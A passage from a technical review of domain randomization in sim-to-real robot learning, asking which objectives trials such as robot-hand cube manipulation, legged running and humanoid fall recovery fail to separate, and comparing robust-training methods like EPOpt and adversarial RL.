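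The trials show that the arm could consistently reach whatever target it was given, but it never had to work out where the puck should go. The trials also never separated the puck's real position from its motion-capture reading.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. At the start of each simulated episode, they multiplied masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, joint damping by 0.3 to 3 and motor gains by 0.75 to 1.5. They also varied the block's dimensions by up to 5% and slightly changed the strength and direction of gravity. To imitate effects missing from the simulator, they added slack in the motors, delays and small random forces on the block.

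The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block's current and target orientations. The policy earned another 5 points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block. As soon as it reached one target, a new one appeared.

The researchers ran ten trials per policy on the real hand and counted consecutive successes. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, went 80 seconds without reaching the target or completed 50 rotations. The main policy had a median of 13 and a mean of 18.8, with individual trials ranging from 1 to 50. Its median in simulation was 50. (A policy trained without any randomization had a median of zero on the real hand.)

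The failures the researchers describe were failures of skill. The hand dropped the block while tilting its wrist, dropped it soon after the start, or got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. A policy trained with the wrist locked did better, with a median of 28.5 rotations. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the hand managed a median of five. With a sphere it never managed more than a few in a row, perhaps because the researchers hadn't randomized any parameters that govern rolling.

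This design made the policy unlikely to learn a wrong goal. One of the policy's inputs was the rotation still needed to bring the block to its target, which is a direct measure of the policy's error. Because the targets kept changing, a fixed preference such as keeping the red face up would have made most trials fail.

The reward was the same whether the block stayed at the target orientation or only passed through it. A new target always followed immediately, so the hand never had to keep the block still. The puck task did require keeping the puck still, because its reward depended on the puck's position at every step, including the last.

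### Automatic domain randomization

The OpenAI team had spent months manually tuning the block simulator. When they reran the resulting policy for a 2019 paper, its mean fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because they had modified the robot hand in the meantime. The lower score clearly reflects lost skill, since the network was the same and its objective can't have changed.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the manual tuning with automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of each parameter as the policy improves. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

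1. It picks a parameter at random, such as friction, and picks either the upper or the lower end of that parameter's current range.
2. It sets the parameter to that end, draws all the others from their current ranges and runs the policy.
3. It records how many targets the policy reached.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the end outward. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inward.

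Between these tests, ordinary training episodes draw every parameter from its current range. Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall amount of randomization by its entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of parameters, and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>L</sup> and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup> are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter *i*. If every range becomes 2.7 times as wide, the entropy rises by about 1.

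Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on the block task first, again with ten real trials per policy. Between an early and a late snapshot of one training run, entropy rose from −0.88 to 0.13 and average successes rose from 1.4 to 13.3. The late snapshot had also trained about twenty times as long, so wider ranges were not the only difference. But a policy with hand-tuned ranges, also trained for two weeks, averaged only 2.7. The best policy, from a longer and larger training run, averaged 32.

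The algorithm tests the limits of the policy's skill, but it can't expose a proxy goal because it counts successes by the same rule that determines reward in training.

### Scrambling a Rubik's cube

The same team then trained the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Standard software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out one at a time. Each move was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. The policy received the target orientation of the cube and the target angles of its six faces. The reward had the same form as in the block task.

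By the end of training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real value is about 9.8). The cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials with the same scramble, which took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. They also recorded how often the hand got at least halfway, or 22 moves. In all but the last row of the table, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

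| Policy | Mean moves completed | Half of the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, best policy | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy, with cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In these trials, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it. The researchers chose this direction because it made the setup easier and less prone to human error, and they considered scrambling as difficult as solving. In either direction, the policy's task was to carry out the next move, so it had no goal of producing a solved cube. The software that chose the moves determined whether the hand solved or scrambled the cube.

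The best evidence of goal-directed behavior was how the policy recovered from mistakes. The robot hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube, but the best policies usually turned it back and then completed the original move, without any change to the target. When a face jammed or the whole cube slipped, the hand often changed its grip and tried again.

A fixed sequence of finger movements could not have done this, so the policy was controlling an outcome. But it had received that target outcome as an input. The target angles covered all six faces, so a wrong turn immediately created a difference between the current state and the target, and training had rewarded the policy for reducing such differences.

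The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several flips and turns under each condition, although the researchers did not measure its success rate. Its memory, which the puck policy also had, probably helped.

### Running without a target input

Some robots receive no target at all, so whatever they pursue has to come from training. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to run. The reward at step *n* was

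$$r = (\mathbf{p}_n-\mathbf{p}_{n-1})\cdot\mathbf{d} \;-\; w\,\Delta t\,\left|\boldsymbol{\tau}_n\cdot\dot{\mathbf{q}}_n\right|$$

The first term is the distance the robot's body moved in the desired direction **d** since the previous step, where **p** is its position. The second term penalizes energy use, calculated from the motor torques **τ**, the motor speeds **q̇** and the length of the time step Δ*t*. The weight *w* was 0.008.

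Tan and colleagues kept the randomization fairly narrow to avoid overly cautious gaits. Mass and motor strength varied between 80% and 120% of their normal values, inertia between 50% and 150%, and the ground's friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. Latency, the delay between a command and the sensor reading that shows its effect, ranged from 0 to 40 milliseconds. The simulator also briefly pushed the robot every 1.2 seconds.

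Randomization alone was not enough. In the original simulator, commands took effect instantly and the motors behaved unrealistically. Tan and colleagues compared three ways of training a trotting controller. For each, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three that did best in simulation and ran each of these three times on the real robot. Controllers from the original simulator performed poorly, and adding random shoves during training did not rescue them. Controllers trained with shoves in a simulator with realistic motors and latency did about as well on the robot as in simulation. (This comparison used shoves instead of randomized parameters, but Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects.)

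*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that controllers trained with an idealized motor model could not take a single step on the real robot without falling, and neither could controllers trained with a more detailed model that the researchers had spent over a week tuning. Randomizing a parameter can help only if the simulator represents that parameter's effect.

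With the improved simulator, Minitaur galloped at 1.18 meters per second in reality and 1.34 in simulation. It trotted at 0.60 meters per second in reality and 0.50 in simulation. Both gaits were about as fast as ones experts designed by hand, but galloping used 35% less power and trotting used 23% less.

The same reward produced a slow walk in the original simulator and usually a gallop in the improved one, so a policy's behavior can change considerably when the physics changes.

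Minitaur could easily have learned a goal slightly different from the intended one. Training rewarded progress in a particular direction, but the designers left the robot's compass heading out of its observations because the sensor reading drifted quickly. They also omitted its rate of turning, so the policy had no direct measure of which way the robot was facing.

If someone had turned the robot 90 degrees, it would presumably have kept running straight ahead, just as skillfully but at a right angle to the desired direction. "Run in direction **d**" and "run the way you are facing" produced nearly the same behavior as long as the robot started out facing the right way and ran straight. Varying its mass or battery voltage doesn't make the two goals easier to tell apart.

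Tan and colleagues could also have missed a change in priorities, because they measured transfer by comparing total return in simulation with total return on the robot. A robot that ran faster but used more energy could have the same total as one that ran slower and used less.

A controller can perform its task while damaging something that the reward does not protect. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a motorized cart to swing a hanging pole upright. The reward penalized the pole's distance from upright, the cart's distance from the center and, very lightly, the voltage. The first controller, trained without randomization, switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second. The swing seemed to be working until the cart's plastic wheel broke, less than two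 seconds into the run.

The simulated wheel could not break, so training did not discourage motor commands that could damage a real one. Xu and Tran added a filter to smooth the commands, which they consider critical for protecting the equipment. They also randomized the physics, gradually increasing the variation during training. In every experiment with the resulting controller, the pole rose far enough for a separate balancing controller to take over.

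### Humanoids that copy human movements

These early experiments needed a lot of computation. Training the hand on the Rubik's cube took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. Training now needs much less computation. According to He and Xu, researchers in 2022 trained a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground in about twenty minutes by simulating thousands of robots in parallel. Much of the recent work has shifted to humanoids.

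*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes GenMimic, a policy that makes a humanoid robot copy movements from AI-generated videos. Software reconstructs the person's movement from the video and adapts it to the robot's body. The policy then receives target positions for points on the body over the next ten time steps.

The researchers trained it on 8,123 recorded human movements. They randomized friction, mass, motor strength, the gains of the joint controllers and the control delay, and they gave the simulated robot random shoves. The main reward for matching the target positions was

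$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_{j} w_j \,\lVert p_j - p_j^{\text{goal}}\rVert^2 / \sigma^2\right)$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the position of point *j* on the robot's body, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the errors grow. The weights *w<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1. The researchers gave more weight to end effectors such as the hands, and less to the lower body, which the generated videos often showed inaccurately.

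They tried 43 movements on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, two to six times each, and judged by eye whether the robot had reproduced the movement.

| Type of movement | Number of movements | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures in place | 12 | 100% |
| Steps or leg raises combined with gestures | 15 | 40% |
| Turns combined with gestures | 12 | 41% |
| Walking combined with gestures or turns | 4 | 60% |

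When a movement combined a gesture with a step, the robot reliably made the gesture but often failed to step. In movements with turns, it reliably ended up facing the right way but often stumbled.

One explanation is that the reward gave less weight to matching the legs than the hands, so a policy could lose little reward by neglecting the steps when conditions were difficult. Stepping is also harder than waving and more likely to cause a fall. The researchers suspect that the videos supplied inaccurate or physically impossible leg movements. These explanations can't be separated using the trials alone. Training the same policy with more weight on the legs and testing it on accurate recordings would help distinguish them.

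Even if the reward weights are to blame, this would not be goal misgeneralization, because the policy would be following the priorities its designers wrote into the reward. A person watching a video of someone stepping forward and waving might consider the step as important as the wave, but the reward gave the step less weight.

### Humanoids that fall and get up

Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, trained the same model of robot to soften its falls and stand up again. They randomized friction, bounciness, starting poses and terrain. They also pushed the simulated robot, cut power to some of its joints and distorted its depth camera images. They give no numerical ranges for these variations.

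This robot receives no target when it falls. In training, a "teacher" policy first learns in simulation, where it receives the shape of the ground and a series of target poses from nine recordings of people falling and getting up on flat ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the depth camera and the robot's sensors for its own position and movement.

The student has to infer which pose to aim for and how that pose fits the terrain. Of the trials described here, this one comes closest to requiring a policy to work out its own goal, although the student was still trained to match the teacher.

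The teacher's reward could have encouraged the wrong goal even while the robot learned all the necessary skills. The teacher earned reward for following the recordings, which included deliberate falls. A policy could have learned from this to throw itself to the ground and get up again, even when nothing had pushed it.

Azulay and colleagues explain that the student's training favors regaining balance because it starts from unstable positions. They report that the policy keeps a stable posture unless disturbed. On this account, the starting positions steer the policy away from deliberate falls, and the randomized friction contributes little.

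The hardware tests of falling could not fully check this, because the researchers kept the policy switched off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees. A policy that tended to cause falls would have looked the same up to that point. The robot's behavior after standing up is more informative. In simulation, it got up and did not fall again in about 89% of trials that started on the ground and 91% of trials that started with a fall.

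Azulay and colleagues compared the full policy with a version that had no camera, running five trials on the real robot in each setting. The settings included falls on flat ground, off a platform and toward stairs. Both versions recovered reliably from forward and backward pushes on flat ground. After sideways falls and diagonal pushes toward stairs, the version without a camera sometimes made unsafe contact between its upper body and its surroundings but still stood up. The full policy more often recovered without such contact.

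Getting up and protecting the body are separate objectives, and the robot sometimes achieved the first without the second. The reward penalized undesired contacts, so the designers had considered safety. Both policies had also learned from a teacher with the same reward. The most likely explanation is a lack of skill, because without a camera the robot couldn't see the stairs in time to avoid hitting them. A count of successful recoveries would not have shown this difference.

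### Objectives that the trials did not separate

The table lists what the engineers varied and kept constant in each main trial. The last column gives pairs of objectives or explanations that the real-world results could not distinguish.

| Trial | What varied in training | What stayed fixed | What the trials did not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck pushing, Peng and colleagues | 95 physical parameters; positions of the puck and target | Reward for having the puck within 7 cm of a supplied target | Moving the real puck and moving its tracked position |
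| Block turning, Andrychowicz and colleagues | Masses, friction, damping, motor gains, size and gravity; target orientations | Reward for approaching and reaching a supplied orientation; penalty for drops | Reaching an orientation and holding it |
| Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues | Physical parameters with automatically widened ranges; target moves | Reward for approaching and reaching a supplied cube state; penalty for drops | Changing the real cube and changing the sensor readings |
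| Four-legged running, Tan and colleagues | Mass, inertia, motor strength, friction and latency; shoves | Reward for progress in one direction, minus energy use; no target input | Running in the desired direction and running straight ahead |
| Copying movements, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* | Friction, mass, motor strength, gains and delay; shoves; human movements | Reward for matching supplied body positions, with less weight on the legs | Missing steps because they earn little and missing them because they are hard |
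| Falling and getting up, Azulay and colleagues | Friction, bounciness, terrain and starting poses; pushes and power cuts | Reward for following human recoveries, avoiding unsafe contact and standing; the student infers its target | Recovering from a fall that has begun and seeking out falls |

The experiments also had few trials. The 20% success rate on the full Rubik's cube scramble is two successes in ten attempts, all with one hand in one laboratory. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning and found no independent replication that met their definition. The block policy's poor results when it was rerun suggest that even the original team can have trouble reproducing a result after the hardware changes.

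## Comparisons of policies trained with and without randomized physics

A robot that succeeds on hardware after training in randomized physics might have succeeded without the randomization. To check, researchers train one policy with it and another without, keep everything else the same, and test both. Peng and colleagues found that their puck policy did worse when they removed even one source of variation, but results differ for other robots. These comparisons can also reveal drawbacks of randomization, which matter for goal invariance because a policy can still complete its task while doing worse on something else that its reward function includes, such as speed.

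### A pendulum on a drone

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, compared two policies for balancing an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. (GzDRL is their software for reinforcement learning in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator.) They trained one policy with fixed physics. For the other, the simulator drew new random values for the mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, each within 10% of its normal value.

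| | Trained with fixed physics | Trained with randomized physics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | 428 | 398 |
| Reward in 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics | 440 | 643 |

The second policy scored 46% higher in the test. Scores varied a lot between episodes, but over 1,000 episodes that variation mostly averages out. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the comparison appears to involve only one policy of each kind. In a separate hovering task, Haridevan and colleagues trained five policies that differed only in their random seeds, and their final scores had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. If the pendulum task is at all similar, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 46%.

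Haridevan and colleagues describe the randomized policy as having learned "more conservatively", citing its lower training score. That score is weak evidence of caution because the two policies were trained under different physics, and the randomized policy's task was harder. Testing both policies at the normal parameter values would better measure any performance lost to randomization, but the study reports no such test.

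### A four-legged robot that didn't need randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), an older study on a real robot, found a clearer drawback to randomization. Xie, Da and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and pace. The reward measured how closely the robot's joints, position and orientation matched a rough reference motion, and an operator supplied the gait and the desired speed. Policies trained with fixed physics worked on the real robot without any adaptation. The trotting robot stayed up with an extra 10 kilograms on its back, and also with an artificial delay of 16 milliseconds, compared with its own delay of under 4 milliseconds.

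Randomization also didn't fix policies with design problems. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues removed the policy's estimate of the body's velocity and quadrupled the setting for how stiffly the motors hold their positions. With either change, the policies failed on the real robot whether or not they had trained with randomized physics. Without the velocity estimate, the robot couldn't control its sideways motion and often fell over.

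The table shows the largest disturbances that the pacing policies without a velocity estimate survived in simulation, averaged over three policies of each kind.

| Disturbance | Fixed physics | Randomized physics |
|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 18 kg | 9 kg |
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N |
| Uphill slope | 4° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 7° | 9° |

The policies trained with randomized physics tolerated less added mass than those trained without it, even though their training included masses up to 20% above and below normal. The main benefit of randomization was tolerance for delays about ten times as long as the real robot's.

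Randomization also slowed the robot down. With the standard design, a trotting policy trained in randomized physics reached at most 0.9 meters per second, compared with 1.1 for a policy trained without it. The difference was the same in simulation and on the real robot. Randomizing only the delay worked much better for its narrow purpose, raising the longest delay the policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause trouble for a given robot.

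The robustness tests counted a policy as successful if the robot kept its balance for more than ten seconds, even if it did not reach the commanded speed. A policy could therefore pass by giving up speed for balance.

### Why wide ranges make policies cautious

A policy that can't detect which physics settings are in use has to behave the same way under all of them. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterward. A behavior that causes falls under a modest number of settings can therefore earn less reward overall, even if it does slightly better under all the others.

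Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a reward that makes this trade-off easy to see. At each step, the hopper earned

$$r = v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1$$

where *v* is its forward speed, the second term penalizes effort (a rough measure of energy use), and the last is a bonus for staying upright. The episode ended if it fell.

Suppose a robot with this kind of reward has two gaits and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. (The numbers are invented.) The fast gait earns 2 points per step for speed and loses 0.3 for energy, while the slow gait earns 1.2 and loses 0.1. On a floor with average grip, the robot doesn't fall with either gait. On a slippery floor, it falls after 100 steps with the fast gait but stays upright with the slow one.

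| Gait and floor | Speed | Energy | Staying upright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, average grip | 2,000 | −300 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Fast, slippery | 200 | −30 | 100 | 270 |
| Fast, mean over a mix with 30% slippery floors | 1,460 | −219 | 730 | 1,971 |
| Slow, any floor | 1,200 | −100 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

When every training floor has average grip, the fast gait scores 600 points higher than the slow gait. The slow gait scores higher once slippery floors make up more than about a quarter of the mix, and its lead is 129 points when they make up 30%.

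The reward function is the same in both cases, with one point for each unit of speed and one for each step upright. But extra speed shortens the robot's time upright more on the mixed floors. Switching to the slow gait there loses 260 points for speed but saves 119 on energy and gains 270 for staying upright.

If both trained robots then walk on a floor with average grip, one is fast and the other slow, even though both policies are optimal for the same reward, averaged over different floors. An observer might wrongly conclude that the slower robot's designers cared more about saving energy. The range of friction in training works almost like a second set of weights on the reward terms, although engineers usually choose that range to reflect their uncertainty about the floor, not their priorities.

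A robot that could sense how slippery the floor was could use the fast gait on floors with average grip and the slow gait on slippery ones, and would average 2,520 points.

### The cost of not knowing the physics

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, measured how much a policy gains from information about the physics. They trained all their policies in randomized physics. The ordinary policy received only the current state and, unlike the puck policy, had no memory. An "oracle" policy also received the true physical parameters, which is possible only in simulation. The remaining policies received a description of the physics that a second network inferred from recent movements.

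The first task was to control a simulated pendulum. Gravity and the pendulum's length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times the normal value. Iannotta and colleagues averaged scores over ten training runs; all scores were negative, and higher was better. When all three parameters varied, the ordinary policy scored −575 and the oracle −384. The best of the inferring policies scored −382, about the same as the oracle. When only the mass varied, the ordinary policy was much closer to the oracle, scoring −175 to the oracle's −148. In this task, most of the ordinary policy's shortfall came from not knowing the physics, and a policy could avoid it by inferring the physics while running.

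In the second task, a real robot arm had to push a box to within three centimeters of a target. One version randomized the box's mass and its friction with the table and the tool, and the other also randomized the box's center of mass. Iannotta and colleagues trained three policies for each method and tested each policy in 60 real trials with different boxes and surfaces. The table shows average success rates.

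| Method | Mass and friction: simulation | Mass and friction: real robot | With center of mass: simulation | With center of mass: real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Inference trained by predicting the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Inference trained on the true parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Inference trained on the policy's own objective | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

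In the harder version, two of the three methods that infer the physics succeeded on the real robot about as often as ordinary randomization and earned less reward on average. For one of them, this was partly because one of its three training runs never produced a competent policy.

Reward and success rate could also rank policies differently. In the easier version, the best policy trained on its own objective succeeded in pushing the box to within three centimeters of the target in 92% of real trials, against 82% for the best policy trained by predicting the next state. But the reward depended on the box's distance from the target at every step, and the second policy earned slightly more (−297 against −302) because it finished its successful pushes sooner and left the box closer to the target when it failed.

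### Training for the worst cases

Some methods encourage caution on purpose. EPOpt, the method that Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced, replaces the average return over all the sampled physics with the average over the worst part. In the notation used earlier for the training objective, it maximizes

$$J_\varepsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[\,G(\pi,\mu)\;\big|\;G(\pi,\mu)\le q_\varepsilon(\pi)\,\big]$$

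where *q*<sub>ε</sub>(π) is the level that the policy's return falls below for a fraction ε of the sampled parameters. This quantity is known as the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1, it is the ordinary average. As ε shrinks, it approaches the return under the worst physics in the range.

In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 sets of physical parameters and runs one episode with each. With ε = 0.1, it keeps the 24 episodes with the lowest returns and updates the policy using only those. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that using small values of ε from the start made learning unstable, perhaps because the policy needs to explore and find good behavior first, so they used all the episodes for the first half of training.

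If only 10% of the floors in the two-gait example are slippery, the fast gait averages 2,457 points over all floors, compared with 2,100 for the slow gait. But the fast gait's worst tenth of episodes average 270, so the slow gait scores higher with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.5, slippery floors make up a fifth of the worst half, and the fast gait scores higher again, with an average of 2,214. The choice of ε affects the balance between speed and staying upright, just as the range of friction does.

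The hopper results show a similar tradeoff. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested policies across the range of values.

| ε | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. At least a quarter of the test results were below that level with ε = 0.5, compared with fewer than a tenth with ε = 0.1. The mean dropped by only 2%, and the median dropped too. A hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps gets the same upright bonus at any speed, so the lower median must come from slower hopping, more effort or both. Lowering ε further to 0.05 reduced all three figures.

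Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies with a single torso mass, and these fell when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with EPOpt on a range of masses did well at all of them, with almost no loss of performance at any one mass. Even when training kept the mass constant and varied only the other parameters, a policy coped with a broad range of masses. Xie and colleagues found instead that randomization made some policies less robust, but they used a different robot and training method. The hopper results come entirely from simulation.

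Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had a second network, the adversary, learn to make the robot fail. The adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as its feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

where ν is the adversary's policy and *b<sub>t</sub>* is the force it applies at step *t*. The algorithm trains the robot's policy for a while against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against a fixed robot policy, and so on. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that many physical differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force that opposes the movement of the feet.

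One study trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks and compared the best ones with no adversary present. Adversarial training raised the score from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker, and from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running "half-cheetah". Scores fell by about 1% or less on two other tasks and were equal on a pendulum task. The adversarially trained policies also performed better with new masses and friction coefficients, although training had used only the standard values.

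Pinto and colleagues warn, however, that large adversarial forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assumed a well-chosen range of disturbances, and proposes a way to train a useful policy even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard ones. Regret-based training handles environments where the task is impossible by comparing the policy's return with the best achievable return. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), adversarial training can be unstable and fail to converge even in simple linear systems, and the original method has no explicit way to control the risk of catastrophic events.

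EPOpt and adversarial training both search for physics in which the policy earns little reward, so neither would reveal a proxy goal that earns full reward in every training world. One such goal is reaching the right end of a corridor when the cheese is always there.

### When training without noise works better

Agents trained under difficult conditions do not always perform best under them. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents on 60 versions of simple video games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. In some versions, they added random numbers to the transition probabilities, so the game occasionally jumped to a state the normal rules did not allow. These numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise.

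For each noisy game, Bono and colleagues tested agents trained in it and agents trained in the original game. They averaged the results over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. In many cases, agents trained in the noise-free game did better in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game itself. They saw the same effect with more meaningful changes. For example, Pac-Man agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

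Zewe (2025), in *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, quotes Bono's comparison with tennis, in which a player may master the shots more easily indoors and then play better on a windy court than someone who learned in the wind.

The effect was not universal. To find out when it occurs, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried. The agent trained in the noise-free game usually did as well or better when both kinds of agent had explored largely the same combinations, but the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better when they had explored different ones.

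This could help explain why Haridevan and colleagues got the opposite result with their pendulum. A small change in mass or inertia may take an unstable pendulum into states that a policy trained with fixed physics has rarely seen. No one has tested that explanation, and the two studies used very different kinds of noise. Bono and colleagues tested game agents, not robots. Most of these agents learned a table of values for each state and action, although the study reports consistent results for Pac-Man agents that used neural networks.

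The comparisons also used only total rewards, so they don't show whether noise made the agents cautious, for instance by keeping Pac-Man away from the ghosts even when that meant eating less food, or just made the game harder to learn.

### How well the studies isolate what transfers

He and Xu graded the 185 transfer claims in their November 2026 survey by how well the experiments supported them. To reach the second-highest grade, a study had to compare conditions that differed only in what was transferred, with the same learning budget in the target setting and the same test procedure. For the highest grade, it also had to report the number of trials or training runs and how much the results varied.

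Of the 185 claims, 145 (78.4%) reached one of these two grades, but only 15 (8.1%) reached the highest. The proportions were similar for the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality, with 34 in the top two grades and three in the highest. Where a measure of dispersion is missing, the researchers may have run their comparison only once, or repeated it without reporting the variation. One person did the main grading, and He and Xu selected the papers without trying to cover the whole field, so these percentages may not be typical of robot learning in general.

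For each of these claims, He and Xu found no independent replication, which would have required a group sharing no authors with the original study to rerun the same comparison under closely matched conditions.

An earlier team trained Laikago robots to imitate animals and found that randomization alone did not make the policies work on hardware. Xie and colleagues got their Laikago policies to work without randomization. Their further tests suggest that the velocity estimate and the softer motors made the difference, and a replication would check such details.

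## What is inside policies that adapt to changing physics

A policy that can infer the physics of its environment can adapt its behavior instead of using one cautious behavior everywhere. To do this, its network must carry some information about the physics. If the network represented its goal separately from that information, new physics could change the physics information without changing the goal, which would be a mechanism for goal invariance. Researchers have found information about physics inside many robot policies, but they have much less evidence that goals are represented separately, and the best of that evidence comes from a maze game.

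### A compressed code for physics

Rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, separates information about the physics by design. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used it to train a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk on sand, mud, rubble and oily plastic. The method works like this:

1. The simulator describes the robot's physical situation with 17 numbers: three for the mass of its load and where it sits, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. This list is "privileged", meaning that only a simulator can supply it.
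2. An encoder network compresses the list into a code of eight numbers. The policy receives the code along with the robot's current state and previous action, and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
3. Another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code from the robot's states and actions over the last half second. This is possible because the same command moves the joints differently under different physics. The policy acts on the module's own estimates during this stage. These are poor at first, so the module also learns from bad walking.
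4. On the real robot, the module replaces the encoder. It updates the code 10 times a second, while the policy chooses actions 100 times a second.

With μ for the physical parameters, *f* for the encoder and *g* for the adaptation module, this is

$$z = f(\mu), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, a_{t-1}, z), \qquad \hat z_t = g(s_{t-50},a_{t-50},\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

and the module's training minimizes the squared difference between its estimate *ẑ* and the true code *z*.

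Kumar and colleagues tested several controllers in simulations that redrew the physics about once every 100 steps, from slightly wider ranges than in training.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true code (possible only in simulation) | 76.2% |
| Policy with the estimated code | 73.5% |
| Ordinary policy trained in randomized physics, with no code | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
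| Same policy as in the first two rows, with the module off | 52.1% |

Estimating the eight-number code worked much better than estimating the physical parameters. Some parameters have the same effect on the robot's motion, so no module could tell them apart. The code doesn't need to separate them, because it only has to lead to the right action. Even so, at least two of the eight numbers changed when the robot stepped onto the oily plastic and began to slip, and they stayed changed after it recovered its gait.

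The robot received no target. Its reward favored forward speed up to 0.35 meters per second and penalized sideways movement, wasted work, hard footfalls and several other things. The penalties grew on a fixed schedule during training, regardless of the physics. A network doesn't need an internal signal for something constant, so this objective could be spread through the weights of the policy and the encoder. Researchers looking for a goal signal would have nothing to compare, because the robot never had a different goal.

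The physics code also depends on the objective. Training shaped it to increase reward, so it keeps the physical differences that matter for this task and can discard the rest. A wrong code can also change which part of the task the robot accomplishes. When the module was off, the real robot rarely fell under loads of more than eight kilograms, but it didn't move forward. The same policy walked with up to 12 kilograms when the module was on.

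### What the cube policy's memory contained

The robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, described in 2019, had a general-purpose memory but no built-in physics code, and its training did not supply the values of the physical parameters. Akkaya and colleagues examined this memory with probes, which are small separate networks that predict a fact about the world from another network's internal activity. Each probe predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average.

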